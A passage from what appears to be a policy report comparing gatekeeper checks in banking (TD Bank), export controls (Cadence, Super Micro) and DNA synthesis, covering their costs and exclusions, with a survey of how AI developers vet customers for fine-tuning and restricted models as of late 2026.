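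Regulators knew about many of the weaknesses. In 2013 they fined TD $37.5 million after it failed to report about $900 million in suspicious activity linked to a Ponzi scheme. In 2015 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told the bank to monitor high-risk customers more closely. TD assured examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that it was developing the necessary rules, but never put them into use. It had a qualified compliance officer and written policies, so parts of the program looked adequate on paper. Regular inspections are the feature that most distinguishes banking from the other two regimes. Examiners found the problem through them, but TD did not fix it for about a decade.

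### A launderer whom the tellers recognized

Branch staff did notice some of the criminals. Da Ying Sze, whom they knew as David, moved about $474 million through TD between 2018 and early 2021. He deposited cash into accounts that other people had opened for themselves or for shell companies, then quickly moved it out by wire transfer or bank check. In July 2020 a camera in a Manhattan branch recorded him handling a $372,000 cash transaction while the account's owner sat in the background. Sze gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

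Sze used stand-ins to get past the bank's check on who controlled the money, but he then came to the counter himself, which gave the bank another chance to catch him. Employees had little doubt that they were seeing money laundering. When one asked how this was not money laundering, a colleague in the back office replied, "oh it 100% is."

Some branches sent internal reports, but the understaffed team that received them had a backlog. In August 2020 a manager let the team tell branches that they didn't need to report the same customer again unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the risk. TD eventually filed suspicious activity reports on the network, but omitted Sze and about 30 percent of the suspicious activity. The bank also filed 564 reports of large cash transactions, worth $413 million, that did not name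 him as the person at the counter. TD's form made this mistake more likely because it filled in the account holder's details automatically.

Sze told investigators that he had tried many financial institutions and used TD most because it was by far the most permissive. Managers at TD acknowledged in 2019 that another group of launderers was moving to TD because of safeguards at other banks. Launderers therefore choose a bank by how its safeguards compare with those of other banks.

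Another network posed as a jewelry business and deposited more than $122 million in cash in one TD account. In 2011, the bank had switched off its alert rule for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate it, and left it off for 11 years. The Department of Justice calculated that the old rule would have produced about 161 alerts on this account in 13 months. TD reported nothing until law enforcement contacted it in April 2022.

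### Employees who sold accounts

A third weakness was the bank's own staff. Five branch employees opened accounts for launderers for bribes of $50 to $2,500 per account. The launderers deposited money into these accounts in the United States and withdrew about $39 million in cash in Colombia, in almost 195,000 transactions. This required many bank cards. TD's policy allowed 15 per business account, but no control enforced the limit, and insiders issued more than 50 on some accounts. One insider opened more than 100 accounts for people who weren't present, including one while the branch was closed.

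TD's analysts had described this pattern in 2019 and recommended looking for employees who were helping the launderers. Over the next 18 months the bank adopted none of their recommendations, partly because tighter rules might annoy ordinary customers. Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. The bank identified the corrupt employees only after police arrested one of them in October 2023.

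Even a decision to drop a customer took a long time to carry out. For much of the period, one employee handled thousands of account closure requests a year, and between 2018 and 2021 a closure took almost four months on average. Customers whose accounts were awaiting closure moved another $5.16 billion in the meantime. A developer could cut off a customer of a hosted model within minutes of deciding to, but only if somebody is responsible for acting on the decision.

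FinCEN found that TD had willfully failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. The bank agreed to a criminal fine of $1.43 billion, a forfeiture of $452 million and a civil penalty of $1.3 billion, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). Penalties from two other regulators count toward these sums, so the total is a little over $3 billion. TD also accepted five years' probation and outside monitors. The total is more than four times the laundered money that investigators traced, but the penalties came ten years after the bank's failures began.

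### Cadence and the university with two names

Cadence, based in California, sells software and hardware that engineers use to design chips. One of its Chinese customers was the National University of Defense Technology, which answers to China's Central Military Commission. BIS put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because it had used American components in supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions. From then on, Cadence needed a license to supply the university.

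Cadence's records also listed a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC), at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha. The university's campus in the same city included 54 Deya Road. Cadence admitted in the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) that CSCC was an alias for the university. Between 2015 and 2020 Cadence made 56 unlawful exports to it, worth $45.3 million.

Cadence's export control officer had told colleagues about the listing on the day it happened. Three months later the head of sales in China warned staff to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016 a salesperson told one of the university's professors that future projects could go ahead under the CSCC name or any other. In 2019 a manager had a colleague recall a weekly e-mail that linked CSCC with the Chinese army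 and resend it without the reference.

Matching names against the Entity List would not have exposed CSCC, because BIS didn't add that name until June 2022, more than seven years after it listed the university. The suspended Affiliates Rule might not have helped either, since it depends on tracing a company's owners and Cadence's compliance staff could find no public record that CSCC existed.

### What Cadence had reason to know

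To show that Cadence had "reason to know" of the link between CSCC and the university, the Bureau of Industry and Security cites in particular that Cadence's equipment was on the university's campus and that CSCC and the university shared personnel (*Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2025). Cadence's customer records listed professors with university e-mail addresses as the contacts for CSCC, and Cadence's technicians knew they were working on a military site.

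Some employees in China actually knew who the customer was and hid it from the compliance staff. This did not protect Cadence, which accepted responsibility for what they had done. The criminal charge required a knowing and willful violation, but BIS could base its civil case on either knowledge or reason to know. A gatekeeper therefore can't safely leave information about a customer scattered across departments. Until 2019 Cadence had only one export control officer to bring that information together.

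Sales commissions may explain some of the secrecy. In 2020, commissions potentially linked to CSCC made up almost half of one salesperson's total pay. For three more senior employees the share was below 1.5 percent, so commissions seem a poor explanation for their part in it.

Cadence discovered the problem itself in 2020, when new rules on military customers led its compliance staff to review its Chinese accounts. They found the university e-mail addresses and the equipment on campus, and Cadence ended its business with CSCC that September.

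Cadence then let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer closely linked to the university. This time Cadence confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal entity, obtained verifiable addresses, and had Phytium sign an assurance that no listed party would use the tools. But it was still dealing with largely the same people. CSCC's head had told a Cadence executive that CSCC was effectively Phytium, and in December 2020 a salesperson named one university professor as the contact for both. Phytium passed the identity check, but the important evidence was about who would use the tools.

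BIS counted the transfers to Phytium as two violations, in addition to the 56 exports. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium in March 2021, a month after BIS sent Cadence a subpoena and a week before BIS listed Phytium. Cadence got no credit for voluntary disclosure because it had not reported the matter promptly, but it got a 20 percent reduction in its criminal fine for cooperating and improving its controls.

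The two agencies credited part of their fines against each other. According to Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues in *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, Cadence paid a net $140.6 million. That includes the forfeiture of $45.3 million, the full value of the goods. The remaining penalty was about $95 million, roughly twice the value of the goods.

### The Super Micro allegations

The indictment of March 2026 alleges that people inside Super Micro worked against the company's own checks. It names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a fixer. The account that follows is the prosecutors', taken from the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

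Liaw and Chang arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers containing restricted Nvidia chips as if for its own use. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, often went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get the orders approved inside Super Micro, the group and Company-1's executives prepared false records that named Company-1 as the end user.

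The $2.5 billion figure covers all of Company-1's purchases in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say "massive quantities" of servers reached China, but the firmest amount they give is at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-center space for the servers it was buying.

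Before an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, the group allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working dummy servers. They reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they moved to the dummies.

Almost all of BIS's end-use checks take place after shipment, so this method threatens the whole program. If the dummies had fooled the inspector, BIS might have recorded the visit as favorable. Inspectors could reduce the risk by switching on a random selection of servers instead of reading their labels. A company that hosts fine-tuned models doesn't have this problem because the models run on machines it controls, but a customer can still lie about what a model is for.

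### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027.

*Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board, and that Chang has not appeared in court. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial will start in March 2027, four months later than planned. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says that it is a victim of the scheme and that its current senior leaders did not know about it.

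Sun's plea establishes his guilt and makes the account of a conspiracy more credible, but it doesn't prove what Liaw or Chang did. No court has yet ruled on how many servers reached China.

### Why DNA synthesis is different

DNA manufacturers screen domestic orders voluntarily, so prosecutors could not bring a case like TD Bank's against one merely for screening badly. A lack of penalties in the industry would therefore not be evidence of good screening. The public learned what happened at TD and Cadence because both companies were forced to hand over e-mails and explain their decisions. If no DNA manufacturer had been penalized, none would have been forced to do the same. Test orders have shown that DNA manufacturers let suspicious orders through, but outsiders know much less about why.

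The White House policy of November 2026 will make some enforcement cases possible once it is fully in force. The most likely is probably a False Claims Act case against a supplier that falsely certifies that it screens its orders. A supplier that carries out the required checks but misjudges a customer would be harder to punish.

### Who noticed first

If the Super Micro allegations are true, people working for the gatekeeper in all three cases had grounds for suspicion well before the government brought charges. TD's tellers recognized Sze as a probable launderer, Cadence's technicians knew they were on a military campus, and Super Micro's compliance team put the shipments on hold. At each company, people with more authority or a stake in the sales ignored the information, hid it or overrode it.

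The gatekeeper's own checks worked best at Cadence, where the compliance review led the company to drop CSCC, though only after five years and a change in the rules. At TD, law enforcement exposed the jewelry network and the corrupt employees. It is unclear from the published accounts what first led investigators to Super Micro's servers. No whistleblower is mentioned in the published accounts of any of the three cases, but there may have been one, since investigators have good reasons to protect an informant.

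These cases can't show how common each kind of failure is, because prosecutors pursue only the schemes that someone detects and that they can prove. Cadence's employees wrote down that they were disguising a customer, which made the case against the company much stronger. A salesperson who arranged the same disguise by telephone might never appear in a court record.

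## What the checks cost and whom they exclude

Companies pay for staff and software to check customers, governments pay for supervisors and licensing officers, and honest customers wait, hand over documents or lose service. Most estimates cover only one of these burdens. The best figures come from banking, while for DNA synthesis even a rough estimate has to rest on assumptions.

### What 11 banks spent

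GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2020) gives the most detailed figures, covering what 11 American banks and credit unions spent on anti-money-laundering compliance in 2018. GAO counted staff time, software and outside contractors, but not fines or office space. The totals ranged from about $14,000 at a tiny credit union to about $21 million at one of the two largest banks.

Small banks spent less in total but more in proportion to their size. Compliance took about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest, compared with 0.6 percent at the three largest. This is partly because some tasks take a small bank as long as a large one, or longer if it has no software. In 2018 FinCEN sent banks 28 lists of suspects to look for in their records. One small credit union searched for every name by hand, which took about eight hours per list, or 224 hours over the year, and made up about a third of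 its compliance costs. The other ten banks used software, and most needed an hour or less per list.

Customer checks were the largest item, at 29 percent of compliance costs on average, followed by reports to the government at 28 percent. The true share for customer checks is probably higher, because GAO counted software separately and all ten banks that bought software used it partly for these checks.

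The banks spent an average of $15 per account on checking new customers. Staff needed about half an hour for a personal account and more than an hour for a business account, where they often had to identify beneficial owners. The average gives every bank equal weight, although some opened fewer than 200 accounts that year and one opened more than 500,000. Bank size doesn't explain the differences in spending well, since the two largest banks spent $44 and $6 per account.

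The beneficial ownership rule, which banks had to follow from May 2018, added a one-time cost. One of the largest banks spent $3.7 million preparing for it and opened about 36,000 company accounts that year, or roughly $100 per account. A small credit union spent less than $100 and opened one company account. The cost per account would fall for both in later years as they opened more accounts under the same procedures.

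Once an account is open, most of the cost of the checks comes from false alarms. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine suspicious activity reports. It spent about $4,100 per report, or about $5 per alert. Across the banks, monitoring and investigation made up 83 percent of the cost of suspicious activity reporting, and completing and filing the reports made up 7 percent. More accurate alerts could therefore save banks much more than a shorter form would.

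The 11 banks GAO studied are not a representative sample, and GAO didn't assess how well their checks worked, so a low cost may reflect either efficiency or neglect. TD Bank, for example, kept its compliance budget flat for years, and its costs would have looked low in such a study.

### Totals for the whole industry

In its April 2026 proposal, FinCEN estimated that the average bank or credit union spends $598,700 a year on its AML program and the median one $414,300. It put the total for all banks with a federal regulator at $3.7 billion to $5.4 billion. Its method resembles the one it had used to extrapolate from GAO's study and a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis survey of community banks. FinCEN acknowledges that the data for a robust estimate are scarce.

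The lower total seems to be the median spending per bank multiplied by the number of banks, and the upper total the average multiplied by the same number, since both imply about 9,000 institutions. The upper total is probably the better estimate, because multiplying the median gives too low a total when a few large banks spend far more than the rest. If customer checks account for 29 percent of spending across the industry, as they did on average at GAO's 11 banks, they cost American banks up to $1.6 billion a year.

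Even the upper figure may be too low, because an estimate based on smaller banks could miss much of what the biggest American banks spend. The largest bank in GAO's study trained about 11,500 employees in AML rules, while the biggest American banks each employ more than 200,000 people and have more foreign customers to check.

Industry figures are far higher. Mayer Brown's *FinCEN Issues Request for Information on AML Compliance Costs* (2025) cites a 2024 survey that put compliance costs at more than $60 billion a year, over ten times FinCEN's upper figure for banks. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, has published a similar total for the United States and Canada.

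Vendors' headline totals are weak evidence, partly because a large number helps to sell software. The people who answer such surveys usually work in compliance and estimate their own department's costs. They may include sanctions screening and fraud prevention, some of which a bank would do even without AML rules. The surveyor then extrapolates from the answers to thousands of institutions that did not take part, so a few large answers can add billions to the total. The $60 billion figure may still be right, but readers can't check it as they can GAO's figures, which break down each bank's spending by task.

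Better data on other businesses may come from the Treasury. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) proposed a survey of direct compliance costs at non-bank financial institutions, such as casinos and money transmitters. Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the plan had shrunk to a voluntary pilot survey that trade associations would distribute to money services businesses. Businesses with high costs have the most reason to answer, so the results may overstate typical costs.

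Government supervision adds to the cost of the checks. The FDIC planned to spend $1.35 billion on supervision in 2026, the Federal Reserve spent nearly $2.2 billion on supervision and regulation in 2024, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency spent $1.2 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN. These sums cover every aspect of a bank's safety, and the share spent on AML examinations is unknown. If it were 5 percent, these examinations would cost about $240 million a year, somewhat more than FinCEN's own budget of $190 million.

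### Waiting for an export license

According to BIS, applicants waited an average of 62 days in 2025, close to the 60 days of 2024 and well within the legal benchmark of 90, even though a 43-day government shutdown slowed the work. If the year's 30,500 applications arrived evenly, about 5,200 were pending at any time (30,500 ÷ 365 × 62).

For an exporter, the wait may cost more than the paperwork. A company that financed a finished $500,000 machine at 8 percent a year would pay about $6,800 in interest over a 62-day wait, and it would lose far more if the buyer gave up and ordered from a German or Japanese competitor. The 62 days is an average, and the hardest cases may take much longer.

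License applications have increased much faster than the number of staff who review them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, a rise of 52 percent after inflation. Funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but more than half of the new ones went to an office that protects American communications technology from foreign threats and has little to do with export licenses. The branch that reviews applications had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the number of applications it processed rose by 53 percent, from about 24,800 in 2013 to 37,900 in 2023. The workload per position therefore rose from about 114 applications a year to 174.

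Applications have since fallen, to about 140 per position in 2025 if staffing stayed the same. It is hard to tell whether that is manageable, because BIS has no long-term workforce plan. It drew up a five-year plan in 2016 but stopped mentioning it in budget requests after 2017. The workload figures BIS gave GAO count applications but don't show how long each one takes.

Poor information sharing causes some avoidable delay for exporters, because the other departments that review applications can't easily see everything BIS knows about a buyer. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign companies on a separate classified website that few officials outside BIS can open. Reviewers told GAO that they have sometimes recommended refusing an application solely to start the formal dispute process, in which BIS shares more of its information.

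The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* asked for $303 million and 830 positions, up from $191 million and 585 in 2024. Of the extra $112 million, $106 million was for enforcement, where each agent was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads. Only $6 million was for the licensing branch, to hire engineers and other specialists. Enforcement received an increase of $44 million for 2026, less than half of what the bureau had requested.

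The licensing branch's 2024 budget of $74.2 million works out to roughly $2,400 for each of the 30,500 applications in 2025. This overstates BIS's own licensing costs, since the branch also writes rules, investigates imports and surveys defense suppliers, but it leaves out the time that other departments spend on reviews.

Much less is known about what exporters spend. BIS officially estimates that filling in a license application takes about half an hour. That excludes classifying the product, screening the buyer and getting an end-user statement, which may take days for a complicated machine. Exporters also need a lot of help with the rules. BIS answered 35,516 phone calls and e-mails in fiscal year 2025, more than one for every license application. Large companies can employ specialists, but a small manufacturer with one foreign order a year has to learn the rules for a single sale or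 pay a lawyer.

### Screening a DNA order

Comparing a DNA sequence with a database costs very little, because a computer does it. SecureDNA, a nonprofit that Kevin Esvelt helped found, offers its screening software free. The expensive part is the staff time spent on orders the software flags.

The manufacturer in the earlier example held up 208 of its 10,000 orders a year, 200 of them from honest customers. If each held order takes two hours of staff time at $60 an hour, follow-up costs $120 per held order and about $25,000 a year, or $2.50 for every order received. If the false positive rate rose from 2 to 5 percent, the cost per order received would rise to about $6, and 500 honest customers would have to wait instead of 200.

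These figures are invented, but they show why the false alarm rate matters more to the manufacturer than the price of the software. They also suggest that companies selling cheap fragments suffer most when rivals don't screen, since an extra $2.50 is an eighth of the price of a $20 fragment but only 0.5% of the price of a $500 gene. The new federal policy covers many cheap orders, and a short sequence is more likely to match a dangerous one by chance.

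Delays may hurt a company that screens orders more than the expense of screening does. A researcher whose order is on hold can buy the same gene from a competitor that doesn't screen, and may stay with that competitor afterward. The first company then loses future sales as well as the money it spent on the check. Large manufacturers therefore have a reason to want a law that requires every company to screen, even if screening costs them only a few dollars per order.

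### Customers whom banks drop

A bank can also control its costs by refusing customers who are expensive to check. Regulators use the term de-risking for when banks drop or avoid a whole class of customers because of perceived risk. The bank may have no evidence against any particular customer.

Ten of the 11 banks in the 2020 study had limited their services to reduce compliance costs, according to GAO. At least six did not offer accounts to money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, and five did not offer online banking or did not let customers open accounts online. One small community bank decided against opening a branch near a college campus because it would have had to monitor many international students.

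Most of these banks didn't charge risky customers more to cover the extra work. One exception was a credit union that welcomed money services businesses and charged them a monthly fee, which helped pay for site visits and other monitoring. An employee of another bank said that without higher fees, such accounts generally don't earn enough to cover the cost of monitoring them. A bank that won't charge higher fees therefore has little reason to keep such a customer, even an honest one.

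Money transmitters are the best-documented case. Many of their customers are migrants who send wages to relatives in poorer countries, and a transmitter needs a bank account to move the money. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) reports a survey covering 2014 to 2016, in which 40 of the 86 responding banks that served transmitters closed at least one transmitter's account for reasons related to money laundering. Common reasons were that the transmitter hadn't supplied the information the bank needed, or that compliance costs made the account unprofitable.

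Only the second of those reasons is clearly de-risking. A bank that closes an account because the customer won't answer its questions is doing what the rules intend. The survey also counted banks rather than transmitters, so it doesn't show how many transmitters lost their last account or how many moved to another bank. Transmitters may have had few alternatives, since only 22 to 43 percent of American banks served them during those years.

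Another GAO survey looked at banks near the border with Mexico. An estimated 80 percent of them, plus or minus 11 percentage points, limited or refused accounts for customers they considered a high money-laundering risk, because these customers drew extra attention from regulators (regreport.info, 2018). GAO's report on the survey, *Bank Secrecy Act*, recommended that regulators review how their rules affect banks' willingness to serve customers. The banking regulators agreed, but FinCEN gave no written response.

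FinCEN can give only an upper bound on how many households nationwide have no bank account because of AML rules. About 4.2 percent of American households, or 5.6 million, had no account in 2023. AML rules explain only some of these cases, since people also go without an account because they have little money or don't trust banks. But the checks could affect more people than this, because the figure leaves out companies and charities, as well as households that have an account but face delays or can't get some services.

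FinCEN expects its proposed reforms to reduce de-risking, because banks could match their checks more closely to the actual risk. That should help people whom banks wrongly treat as risky. The reforms may help money transmitters less, because banks would also have to give more attention to high-risk customers, which could make those customers even less profitable.

Charities that work abroad have similar trouble with banks. GAO asked banks, money transmitters, nonprofits and federal agencies about possible remedies, including a shared store of customer documents known as a know-your-customer utility. A charity would submit documents on its licenses and financial controls once, and every bank could consult them. Some interviewees thought this would lower banks' costs. It would spare charities repeated paperwork, but a bank that fears its examiners could still refuse them.

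DNA manufacturers have similar reasons to avoid customers who are hard to check. A large American university has a biosafety office, a staff directory and years of publications, so a manufacturer can often confirm an order with one phone call. A new company with three employees may have none of these, and a researcher in Kenya or Bolivia may work at a genuine institute that the manufacturer's staff have never heard of. If the order is worth $200 and the check takes a day, refusing the order costs less than checking the customer. It is unclear how often this happens, because manufacturers don't have to publish their refusals and a rejected researcher may buy elsewhere.

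### Stolen identity records

Customer checks also create a store of information that thieves want. American banks must keep identifying details for five years after an account closes. If a bank's accounts last ten years on average, it keeps each record for an average of 15 years, and about a third of its records at any time belong to former customers.

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange that has to identify its customers, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customers' details, including images of identity documents. The criminals used the information to pose as Coinbase and trick people into handing over their money. The theft affected about 69,500 customers. Coinbase expected to spend between $180 million and $400 million on repairs and refunds, or roughly $2,600 to $5,800 for each person affected.

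That is hundreds of times the $15 that a bank might spend to check a new customer. However, most breaches probably cost less per person, because cryptocurrency owners are unusually attractive victims. Thefts are also rare. If one record in 1,000 were stolen at Coinbase's cost per person, the expected loss would be $2.60 to $5.80 per customer, a noticeable addition to the price of a check. Customers would bear further losses themselves, since they can replace a stolen passport but not a date of birth.

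A gatekeeper can reduce this risk by keeping less data. For example, it might record that a specialist company has verified a passport but not store a copy itself, although the specialist then becomes the target. An AI developer that asks for identity documents before it allows fine-tuning would have to protect them in the same way.

### Cost per customer checked

The available figures allow only a rough comparison of the cost per check.

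| Regime | What is checked | Cost | Basis and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | One new account | $15 on average, from $5 to $44 | GAO's 11 banks in 2018; mainly staff time, without software, later monitoring or government supervision |
| Exports | One license application | About $2,400 for the government | The licensing branch's 2024 budget from the Bureau of Industry and Security, divided by 2025 applications; includes the branch's other work, but not the time of other departments or the exporter |
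| DNA synthesis | One order, averaged over all orders | About $2.50 | Hypothetical: 208 of 10,000 orders held, two hours each at $60 an hour; free software |
| DNA synthesis | One held order | About $120 | The same assumptions |

Licensing looks extremely expensive beside the other two because officials from up to four departments may examine each application, but most exports never need a license. Banks check every new customer, so each check must cost only a few dollars and take less than an hour. DNA manufacturers combine the two approaches by screening orders with software and holding some of those it flags for closer review. In the example, a held order costs nearly 50 times as much to screen as the average order, so a manufacturer's total screening cost depends mostly on how many orders its software flags.

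## How AI developers vet customers, and who has got past them

AI developers ask some customers for the same documents a bank would, but mostly for using powerful models rather than for fine-tuning. They control fine-tuning mainly by limiting which models customers can train, and they rarely include their newest and strongest ones. The best evidence of how vetting fails is Anthropic's February 2026 report that three Chinese AI companies had used its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

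### What customers can fine-tune in December 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. Only recent users can start new jobs, which keeps out new impostors but doesn't establish who the existing customers are. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. That seems to leave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from April 2025. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure, so it is unclear whether misuse contributed to it.

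Microsoft sells several of the same models through its own cloud. Its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and OpenAI. Microsoft plans to accept training jobs for GPT-4.1 until at least April 14, 2027, three months after OpenAI stops. An organization that OpenAI shut out in May can therefore try to fine-tune GPT-4.1 at Microsoft instead. It needs a subscription and an employee with the right role in Microsoft's system, but its own administrators assign that role, so the role doesn't establish who the customer is.

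Even the customers Microsoft invites to fine-tune GPT-5 don't get OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI will retire the original GPT-5 from its own service on December 11, 2026, when it will be 16 months old.

Anthropic no longer seems to offer the public any model to fine-tune. When Claude 3 Haiku became available for fine-tuning in 2024, Amazon's Bedrock was the only managed service for training a Claude model, according to *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Haiku as the only Claude model customers could train, and it was available only in Amazon's Oregon region. Amazon retired it there on September 10, according to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*. AWS probably stopped accepting new training jobs months earlier, since it doesn't accept them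 once it has marked a model for retirement. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* still state that the company "may offer" fine-tuning, so private arrangements are possible.

Amazon still lets customers train its own Nova and Titan models, as well as Meta's Llama. In February 2026 it added reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by grading its answers, for Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026).

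Google offers newer models for fine-tuning than the other two leading developers. It opened fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash to customers on November 20, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, and already offered fine-tuning for three earlier Flash and Flash-Lite models. Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper line. Google also launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but its release notes through November 23 don't mention fine-tuning for any of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash is probably the most capable closed model that a customer can fine-tune without an invitation.

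Google Cloud's guide *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* includes no step that requires customers to say what the new model is for. Any vetting has to happen elsewhere, for example when the customer opens a cloud account or when Google screens the training file.

Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker has been open to the general public since December 2025. The company added Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, at the same time (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Every model listed in Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* in April 2026 was open-weight. Customers can now also train the company's own model, Inkling, according to LLM Reference, a catalogue of AI models. Tinker's quick-start instructions begin with opening an account and creating an access key.

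| Seller | Models customers can fine-tune | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Recent use of a fine-tuned model; no new jobs from January 6, 2027 |
| Anthropic | Apparently none | Its terms allow for fine-tuning, but no public offer remains |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash and three earlier Flash and Flash-Lite models | A Google Cloud project |
| Amazon | Nova, Titan, Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen | An AWS account |
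| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and several open-weight models | An Azure subscription |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | An invitation |
| Thinking Machines Lab (Tinker) | Open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, and its own Inkling | An account and an access key |

Several sellers offer OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's own decision about a customer settles little.

### Identity documents and business records

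OpenAI has separate checks for businesses and individuals, and may ask for either or both. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business should be ready to give its legal name, its address and a registration or tax number. The business may also need official documents and proof that the applicant can act on its behalf. OpenAI also wants to know what the business does or how it intends to use the service. It may compare the answers with government records and screen the business for risk before approving the application, declining it or asking for more information.

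OpenAI requires an individual to photograph an original government document, such as a passport or driver's license, and may also require a selfie. It doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs. Each person can verify only one account or organization, which makes it harder for a professional nominee to front for many companies.

OpenAI's instructions don't mention owners. The person who shows a passport may be an employee, or somebody hired for the purpose. When a startup's founder applies in person, the applicant is also the owner. But if a company was set up with somebody else's money, OpenAI could confirm every detail it asks for and still not know who the real customer is.

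OpenAI's verification unlocks extra products for people who already have an account, so a customer who fails it can keep using whatever was available before. A bank normally won't open an account for a new customer it can't verify. OpenAI doesn't specify which models require verification, or whether fine-tuning does. Its only specific example is advertising, which requires the business check. Some models and programs also need a separate review.

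OpenAI's staff can't override a verification result, and the company won't explain individual decisions. In a forum post titled *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer reports being rejected after submitting a government ID and a live selfie, with no chance to try again. If OpenAI rejects an honest person, the mistake may be permanent, though one complaint can't show how often this happens.

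### Limits on country and ownership

For national security reasons, Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The rule covers far more companies than the Entity List and, like the suspended Affiliates Rule, restricts subsidiaries in other countries because of who owns them.

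A seller can enforce a rule about ownership only as far as it knows who owns its customers. A new company in Singapore could apply with a valid address and a valid passport for its director even though its money comes from Beijing. Anthropic would have to trace the company's owners, as exporters would under the Affiliates Rule.

OpenAI's identity check accepts only documents issued by a country or territory that OpenAI supports. This excludes some people, but it is less of an obstacle to a company, which can have an employee with an acceptable passport apply.

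### Programs for trusted customers

Developers vet customers most carefully when they offer capabilities that could help an attacker. Google's Fairwind Program, for example, gives approved organizations versions of Gemini for defending computer systems. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the intended members as a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners.

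Google runs background checks on applicants, covering their security history and whether they have operated ethically. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, an approved organization may give access only to its own teams for cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). The organization must track which employees use the model and how, and may not share or resell access. Google has to judge the customer as well as the prompt because the same request could come from a defender or an attacker.

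Three Gemini 4 cyber models were available through the Fairwind program by late November 2026. Google's release notes list what approved customers can do with the models, such as having them operate a computer or produce very long answers, and the list doesn't include fine-tuning. Approval lets customers use the models but doesn't appear to let them train one.

Anthropic restricts its Claude Mythos models in a similar way. In September 2026 it released Mythos 5.1 to participants in its Project Glasswing and released a sister model, Fable 5.1, to ordinary customers. In November 2026 it opened applications for the current version, Mythos 5.2, to organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in those two fields.

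Anthropic can give an approved virologist a version of the model with looser safeguards, so the virologist doesn't need to fine-tune them away. This could reduce demand for risky fine-tuning from honest users and make the remaining requests easier to examine. It wouldn't help a hospital that wants to fine-tune a model to write in the hospital's own format. Anthropic's terms for trusted access cover "models, features, configurations, or capabilities", which is broad enough to include fine-tuning, but Mythos access is for using a model, not fine-tuning it.

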